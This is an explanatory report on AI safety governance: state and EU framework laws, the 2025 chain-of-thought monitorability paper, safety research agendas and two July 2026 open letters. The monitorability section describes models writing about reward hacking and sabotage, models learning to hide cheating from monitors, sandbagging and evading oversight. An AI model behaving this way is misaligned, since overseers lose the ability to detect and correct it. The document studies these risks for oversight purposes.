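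### The framework as a legal duty

Three sets of rules now cover the document that the companies promised at Seoul. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature amended it in 2026.

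| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by February 2025 | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary if needed to reduce risk | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Thresholds | Company sets its own | Must be measurable, with at least one the model has not reached | Company describes its own | Company describes its own |
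| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above thresholds | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | No duty | No duty |
| Reporting a serious incident | No duty | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Regulator | None | AI Office | Attorney general; emergency services office receives reports | Attorney general; new office in the financial regulator |
| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

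Both states also require companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement was new for some companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to report incidents to any outside body.

SB 53 also settles the question of timing that Google and the parliamentarians argued over. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, so three weeks afterwards is too late. The law also replaces the companies' varying definitions of disaster with a single definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident. The hypothetical attack with 500 victims is well above that threshold, whichever company's model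 the attackers used.

SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The duty to comply is the most important part, because California's attorney general can now take a company to court for ignoring its framework, when in 2024 the company risked embarrassment. However, the legislature left most of the content to the company, which may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Cautious company lawyers therefore have a reason to remove promises that could lead to a lawsuit.

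Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious aims in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation has an innocent explanation, since the two documents use the word "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. But it also makes a broken promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy less likely to breach California law.

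### What legislators took from the companies

Anthropic believes that voluntary frameworks, including its own, "helped to inform" the laws in California and New York and the EU code. Williams and Freund go further and call the frameworks a foundation for all three. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but California's legislative record supports it. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice by publishing them voluntarily. But it found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so reporting had to be mandatory.

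The legislators thus relied on both the success of the voluntary system and its failures. They cited the general practice of adopting frameworks, which Anthropic began in 2023, and did not name the Seoul commitments. The commitments most plausibly helped by spreading frameworks from three companies to ten, which made it harder to call a legal requirement unworkable. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did.

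New York's legislators borrowed heavily from California. Both states use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as does SB 315 in Illinois. The Seoul commitments probably influenced New York only indirectly, if at all.

Neither California nor New York wrote the promise to halt into law. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. New York's legislature approved a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the governor and the bill's sponsors removed it when they agreed to bring the text closer to SB 53.

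The three companies did not directly contradict their Seoul commitments by opposing SB 1047. They objected to the liability the bill would create and to state regulation in place of federal rules. At Seoul they had agreed to respect thresholds they chose themselves, whereas under the bill a court would have interpreted "unreasonable risk". They had been willing to promise restraint as long as they could decide when it applied.

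OpenAI later tried to substitute voluntary commitments for state law. In August 2025, it urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. California did not adopt the part of the proposal about the EU code, but SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard.

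### How the EU code changed between drafts

The AI Act itself cannot have come from the Seoul promise, because EU governments gave the law final approval the same day the companies signed. But the Act left the details for the most powerful models to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code in consultation with about 1,000 participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

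The list of "systemic risks" that companies had to assess changed a good deal between drafts. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Industry groups complained that the code went beyond the Act. In the third draft, the experts kept four risks compulsory (cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and manipulation) and moved discrimination to a second list, which companies only had to consider.

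Civil society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act joined them, arguing that the drafters were narrowing a law parliament had already passed. As a compromise, the final text keeps the same four risks compulsory but also requires signers to follow a process to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

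So companies prevailed on the compulsory list, though their critics restored a duty to look beyond it. The remaining list is fairly close to what the companies' own frameworks already covered. In METR's comparison, those frameworks most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, although automated research no longer has its own entry in the code. A company that had kept its Seoul promise had already done some of the work, which would make signing the code easier.

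The drafters also weakened the requirement for outside testing by adding two exceptions. The code requires independent evaluators to test a model before release, but a company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, but Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest, particularly the part on copyright, as harmful to innovation. This suggests that xAI objected least to the material closest to the Seoul commitments. Meta had made these promises at Seoul to two governments that could not fine it, but would not make them to the EU, which could.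 Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

### Enforcement so far

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied.

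SB 53 made the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote for itself a legal question, whereas a year earlier the dispute would have been about the company's reputation. This is the clearest practical difference between the Seoul promise and the law. It also shows how companies benefit from vague promises, which are difficult to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found in July 2026 that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could halt a release.

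The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while a violation in California could cost it $1 million. A company of that size could treat the California penalty as a minor expense, so California's law depends more on publicity and on the wish to avoid a court case.

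The EU's rules may also affect Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by June 2026. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalised open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safeguards. But Mistral also signed the EU code, which requires a developer with a powerful enough model to give its framework to the AI Office, even if the framework is never published.

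## The 2025 joint paper on monitoring how models reason

In July 2025, 41 researchers, 22 of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, published a short paper on keeping AI models safe by reading the reasoning they write down before they answer. They warned that this method might stop working, and asked developers to measure how well it works and publish the results. Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the paper is a shared research agenda, written for researchers as much as for companies. OpenAI has since done much of what the paper asked, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already studying the subject, so it is hard to tell how much the paper changed.

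### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. When repairing a faulty program, it might write down which test fails, a possible cause and a change to try. A second AI system, the monitor, can read these steps and block the next action or alert a person. Models that cheat often write about it openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

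They had two reasons for expecting the notes to be informative. The first was that models need them for hard tasks. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a word or part of one. If a problem takes more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an interim result and read it back, as people do with long division. Sabotaging a company's research or escaping from its computers would probably take enough planning to require notes, though the authors admitted that some serious harms might not. The second reason was that models usually write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. This is a weaker safeguard because the habit could fade.

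The notes are worth reading partly because of how developers train reasoning models. They usually reward a correct final answer and ignore how the model reached it, so the model gains nothing from notes that look innocent. Korbak and colleagues described four ways in which the notes could become less useful:

- Developers may do much more of this training. Since only the answer counts, the notes could drift away from readable English.
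- They may reward or punish the notes themselves, for instance to make them shorter or less offensive.
- They may change the notes by accident. The same parts of a model can produce both the notes and the answer, so training the answer to look good may affect both.
- They may adopt designs that let a model reason at length internally, without writing anything.

Penalising a model whenever the monitor finds talk of cheating in its reasoning is risky, because the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The alarms stop in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the monitor which has happened.

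### What the authors asked for

The paper gives researchers a list of questions about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. The questions cover how to measure it, how much is enough to rely on, which kinds of training and which designs reduce it, whether models can hide their reasoning on purpose, and how to build better monitors. The paper also makes three requests of developers, with many qualifications.

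| Developers should | Hedges |
|---|---|
| Develop effective tests of monitorability | They share the job with "the broader research community" |
| Publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models | Only once "credible" tests exist, and then "periodically"; they may stop if the tests "demonstrably lack safety value" for their uses |
| Use the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model | They should "consider" the scores alongside other evidence; they "might" go back to an earlier version of a model if its score falls, or "might" accept a lower score in return for better behaviour |

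"Chain of Thought Monitorability" sets no deadline or minimum score and names nobody to check compliance. Its authors wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything, though some had influence at work, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

The paper hedged partly because certain kinds of training on the notes might make models much safer, and the authors did not want to rule them out. They also made no recommendation on whether to show the notes to users, because companies that did so would feel pressure to make the notes look harmless. Still, a developer could follow all three requests and release a model whose reasoning nobody can read, as long as it had considered the drawbacks and recorded its decision.

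### What developers did

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer reporting these measurements. It published a set of tests in December 2025. In April 2026 it promised to include results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It also added results to the cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3. The promise holds only while monitorability "remains an important layer" of OpenAI's safety strategy, a condition much like the one in the joint paper.

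Some models released in 2026 scored worse than their predecessors, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its Astra model discloses one such decline. This disclosure is better evidence of a real commitment than a series of good scores would have been. OpenAI also gave away most of its tests so that other developers "may also begin reporting", which suggests that few were reporting in a comparable way. Anthropic's autumn 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered the related question of whether the notes accurately reflected how the model reached its answers.

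OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to the chain of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. In autumn 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did not disclose whether they trained on the chain of thought. Anthropic was evidently trying not to, because it later reported having done so by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and there had been earlier lapses. Two researchers at Redwood, a safety non-profit, co-wrote the joint paper.

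OpenAI made a similar mistake and concluded that it had probably done little damage to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. Both companies treated the exposure as an error and disclosed it, which is encouraging, but outsiders learn only of the lapses that a company notices and chooses to report.

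The request about design decisions led to a public argument in September 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. A model with this design passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who co-wrote the joint paper, said this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Gizmodo reported. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. He expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" and said OpenAI would share design details later, according to Fortune (2026).

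The joint paper suggested that developers document such a choice in the system card, but only if the new design lacked a monitorable chain of thought. Pachocki could therefore defend OpenAI's conduct without disowning the paper, and Greenblatt could criticise that conduct on the same basis. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's code of practice, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office. The drafters finished that code in the same month as the joint paper, so the paper is unlikely to have influenced it.

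### Measuring monitorability

Researchers have since tried several of the tests that Korbak and colleagues suggested. One was to have an AI model judge whether the notes are clear. Google DeepMind researchers proposed two scores based on this idea in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published in October 2025. The legibility score measures whether a reader can follow the notes, and the coverage score measures whether they contain the steps needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored well.

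OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of whether a monitor can detect specific behaviours. In some of them, researchers change the model's input, such as by adding a hint towards one answer, and check whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence in the model's written reasoning. The model might have given that answer anyway, so they also run the question without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. About 12 of those 18 answers are due to the hint, so a good monitor should flag at least 12. On the score used in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a monitor that flags 9 of the 18 gets 9/12, or 0.75. OpenAI's metric also accounts for false alarms. It multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags by the share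 of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

With only 30 runs, chance can easily affect the result. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI at first saw monitorability fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later concluded that the model was hardly sandbagging at that stage, so the monitor had little to detect. They now use 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether the change had a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score.

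The early results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI found that reading the notes was much more effective than watching only a model's actions and answers, and that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Two large training runs did no obvious harm. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could also nearly match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor, though it used more computing power.

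By the end of 2026, the outlook for monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. Better models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

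Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe what may be a partial remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards notes for being informative about the model's answer. It improved monitorability in three models that had become harder to monitor in different ways. The joint paper had warned about training directly on the notes, as this method does, but no monitor is involved, so the model is not learning to get past one.

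### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is an older agenda with fewer authors, three from Google and one each from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to replace speculation about superintelligence with problems that researchers could start testing at once, and they illustrated each problem with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Research before 2016 | Since then |
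|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to clean faster | Little | Some test environments and measures of impact |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one | Little | A large field |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't keep asking who owns things | Some | A large field |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A lot | Still a field |
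| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | A lot | Still a field |

Reward hacking and scalable oversight have the strongest claim to having become fields after the paper. OpenAI now reads chains of thought to catch reward hacking, and using an AI monitor is itself an attempt at scalable oversight, because people could never read so many chains of thought. Side effects have a weaker claim. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the agenda a landmark, describes a simulated test for side effects. But the topic has no heading of its own in a 2022 successor list, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises as robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

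Researchers still use the five problems to organise the subject, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes them as a commonly cited taxonomy. It is less clear that the agenda caused the subject's growth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that one reason for the lack of earlier research was that a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously. Models have since become that sophisticated, and engineers would have had to deal with the problem whether or not anyone had listed it in 2016.

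### More than 100 contributors in Singapore

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a committee of eight wrote a draft by combining an international scientific report with about a dozen existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI. The participants then commented on it in several rounds.

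The drafters tried to include the topics that people from universities, companies and civil society suggested. They declined to claim that their definitions were better than anyone else's. Their list has 13 subject headings, from forecasting AI's effects on society to verifying that a system meets its specification. Most applicants for a technical safety grant could fit their project under one of them. A funder with enough money for three projects would get less help from this list than from the monitoring paper, which focuses on one property and lists experiments to run on it.

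*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a little more selective. Its contributors, this time from 13 countries, called some needs critical in light of the past year, such as the safety of open-weight models. But they added a new main area, society's resilience to AI failures, and a long list of priorities by policy area. The cyber misuse entry alone covers harder tests of hacking ability, faster patching, monitoring of groups of AI agents and shared incident reporting.

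The 2026 document's breadth did bring in contributors the narrower papers lacked. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, whereas nobody from a Chinese organisation co-wrote the monitoring paper. That makes the 2026 document useful to governments that want to know whether Chinese and American researchers can agree on anything.

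The contributors also conceded that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. On child safety, for instance, they thought the science was comparatively mature and the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt it, which a research agenda can do little about.

### Steering research or recording plans

An agenda may steer researchers towards neglected problems, or it may record what the leading groups already meant to do. The Singapore drafters said openly that they were compiling other people's plans. The monitoring paper also followed earlier work. In March 2025, nine OpenAI researchers published a study of how to catch misbehaviour by reading chains of thought and how models might learn to hide it. Five of the nine co-wrote the joint paper four months later. Five of them also worked on the tests that OpenAI published in December, which Guan, Wang and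 colleagues describe in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Researchers at Google DeepMind had tested whether models could evade such monitors before they proposed their two scores. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the joint paper as an example of its research with AISI, its partner since 2023.

Funders don't seem to have needed the paper either. Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety proposals in February 2025 already listed hidden reasoning in chains of thought as a topic. The AI Safety Fund's grant to Apollo Research for monitoring AI agents came from a call that also predated the paper. UK AISI now treats monitorability as "a priority research area", according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Six of the joint paper's authors worked there when they wrote it, so monitorability may have been a priority there before the paper.

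People who write research agendas often do the research themselves. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2016 agenda, then worked on scalable oversight in the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences. Tomek Korbak, the joint paper's first author, moved from AISI to OpenAI, where he worked on a November 2026 study of what makes models harder to monitor.

Other researchers have also studied the subject, but several borrowed OpenAI's methods. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses OpenAI's metric to follow models through training. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the company's tests to a model that drafts many words at once, and finds it about as easy to monitor as a conventional one. OpenAI's working test may have influenced these researchers more than the list of questions its staff co-signed.

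If the joint paper influenced any developer, it was most likely on disclosure. OpenAI would almost certainly have built its tests anyway. But publishing the scores in system cards, which the paper specifically requested, had no obvious commercial benefit, and OpenAI promised to do it nine months later. However, OpenAI was publishing research on the subject before the paper appeared, and may already have been planning to report the scores when its staff helped write the request.

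## The two letters of July 2026: open models and the pace of development

In the last week of July 2026, rival AI companies and their employees published two open letters to policymakers in Washington. In the first, dated 24 July, technology companies argued against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the second, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of competing developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needed them. OpenAI supported both. The first letter's effect is hard to measure because its signers mainly wanted the government not to act. The second letter made a request that can be checked, and the government is not known to have fulfilled it by early December 2026. Politicians responded to the second letter, but many of them were also responding to a break-in by OpenAI's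 models, which the company had disclosed a week earlier.

### What the open-weights letter was meant to prevent

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including through sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

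Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. The signers conceded that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them. But they argued that people defending against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

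Fortune (2026) described the companies behind the letter as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. Microsoft put the number at more than 270 a day later and has since closed the list. The signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic did not sign.

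None of the signers promised to release a model or make one safer, so a company that sells closed models could sign without changing its business.

### OpenAI's late signature and Anthropic's refusal

Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's initial signatories, but signed over the weekend after its release.

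OpenAI's positions could be reconciled. It had released an open model, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The company wanted a national system for evaluating new models quickly, which is compatible with opposing a ban.

The letter's position on distillation is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier warnings against it. Senior officials had also warned against distillation, and one called Chinese distillation a form of theft. The signers described it as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They also condemned "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign and still object to what it believed Chinese companies were doing. The signers did not specify how to distinguish legitimate distillation from misappropriation, which officials had to decide.

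OpenAI may have needed a few days to approve the text, or it may have noticed how much attention the missing names were getting. The Next Web reported that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, wrote that the companies that hadn't signed were "far more interesting" than those that had. Either way, a signature added under scrutiny is weak evidence of what a company will say in private meetings.

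Anthropic's refusal is more informative because it attracted criticism. David Sacks, a White House adviser, and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei, who said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been the goal. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

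Amodei agreed with the signers that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed with them about safety. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. The signers also favoured rigorous testing, but they did not ask the government to require it.

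If the United States never restricts open models, the letter may be part of the reason. But the administration was only considering restrictions, and the best-known company outside the coalition also opposed a ban. Even officials might not know what they would have done without the letter.

### The employees' letter and its single request

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of only about 160 words, the signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

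The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage missed this, including a CNN story that ABC7 Los Angeles ran under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support.

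The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, 1,324 by 2 August, and 1,386 in a later count on its website. The launch-day list, copied by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, leaving 18 from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously.

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people on LinkedIn who appeared to work there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

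| Company | Signers, evening of 28 July | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are rough because some people have no LinkedIn profile and others still list an old employer. Google's figure is the least reliable. Mowshowitz took 10,219 to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, but the signers included people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably real, though. Even if OpenAI had only 7,000 employees, the share of its staff who signed would be 5%, about half of Anthropic's.

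A low share doesn't show that everyone else disagreed, since many employees may not have seen the letter or wanted to sign in public. The signers were also unusually senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, which made signing fairly safe for their employees. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. At Meta, by contrast, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Each of Meta's 62 signatures may therefore be stronger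 evidence of conviction than each of Anthropic's 533.

A day after the launch, Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only conspicuous absence. Its parent, SpaceX, had signed the open-weights letter. If the other developers ever slowed down together, xAI would be an obvious candidate to free-ride, since its staff had shown no interest in pacing.

### The wording, clause by clause

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told reporters that OpenAI researchers helped to shape it. So at least one company that pacing would restrict helped to shape the request. Little else is known about the drafting, whereas Dan Hendrycks explained to several reporters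 how he had arrived at the 2023 statement on extinction.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, went through the text and called it progress, but "a far cry from real candor". Mowshowitz replied point by point. He shared much of Soares's alarm but thought the drafters had made the right compromises.

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's answer |
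|---|---|---|
| AI could make the future much better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed" | Experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%; a bridge in dispute like that would be closed at once | Agreed that this was the softest sentence, and was sad about it |
| "To realize AI's potential" | Presents AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside" |
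| Society "may need the option to buy time" | Welcome, but "may need" is evasive | With "may" there, the drafters should have been able to write "stop", but would have lost many signers |
| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of recent hacking, while signers may mean the end of humanity | Ambiguous on purpose, and rightly so |
| "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Neither would restrain a machine that keeps improving itself | Both help a little, and the text does not imply that they are enough |
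| "Building on work already underway" | Makes it look as if companies have the problem under control | Ties the request to existing policy to appeal to the White House |
| "deliberately pace" | Another evasive word | A strong choice, because it avoids "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" |

Soares had no such complaint about the sentence on automated research. He called it "Solid!" and was encouraged that so many signers accepted it.

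The signers' comments support Mowshowitz's claim that vague wording attracted signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to pace development could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research was the right target. These five probably would not all have signed a text that included the word "stop". Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left comments, however, so the commenters may not be typical.

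Lauren Deason of Meta signed the letter while noting that "much more clarity will be needed" on what it meant to be able to pace AI. An official who wanted to help would have needed the same clarity, because the letter did not specify whether the tools should count chips, inspect data centres or test models, or who would decide when to use them. A government could respond to "emerging risks" with better cybersecurity and reasonably believe that it had done what the signers wanted.

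Still, the request was more substantial than the extinction statement, whose signers asked for no particular action. It named a government and what that government should support, so anyone can check whether the support followed, although the request had no deadline.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He thought the letter would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That could matter if the developers are in a stag hunt, where each would cooperate if it expected the others to. But all but 18 of the first signers worked for four American companies, so those companies could learn something about one another's staff from the letter but almost nothing about how Chinese developers would behave.

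### "They could just stop"

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers had partly anticipated this objection, so they asked for an international effort, but they did not explain how to bring China into one. Wildeford and others outside the companies saw the need for a third party, and some experts suggested an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control that would let each side check on the other.

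Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answered that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That is a good reason not to stop for long, but companies can manage a short pause. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Sinofsky's point is also stronger for the tools than for the slowdown, because developers could have begun designing ways to verify one another's training runs without waiting for the US government. Schulman said he would like them to do so voluntarily. Some of the work would need governments, especially anything involving China, and a few signers mentioned competition law as an obstacle, but neither problem prevents a company from funding research.

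Other critics suspected the large companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would keep smaller competitors out. One signer, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, called his endorsement "a bit of a conflicted" one because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Pacing would restrict the leaders first because they are at the frontier. But it could also preserve their lead, depending on whether followers were allowed to catch up, which the letter did not address.

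The signers of the open-weights letter had commercial motives too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and start-ups save money by building on models that others have trained. Self-interest is a reason to examine both requests closely, but it doesn't establish which one was right.

### Whether a company can support both letters

Axios wrote that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". Google was in a similar position. It had signed the first letter, and by that evening 199 of its employees had signed the second. As written, the two letters can be reconciled, because the first opposed "premature" restrictions and the second called only for tools that might never be used.

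The two letters would conflict if anyone used the tools for pausing development. Suppose five developers agree to hold AI research systems at a certain level for six months, but one of them has already released the weights of a model just below that level. Thousands of outsiders who never agreed to the pause could keep improving that model. To make the pause work, governments would have to limit either the computing power available to outsiders or the release of models near the frontier. Many signers of the first letter would probably call that a premature restriction.

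OpenAI could easily support both letters in July only because neither made it choose between them. Its support for the second would be more convincing if it had said which open models it would accept restrictions on.

### The break-in a week earlier

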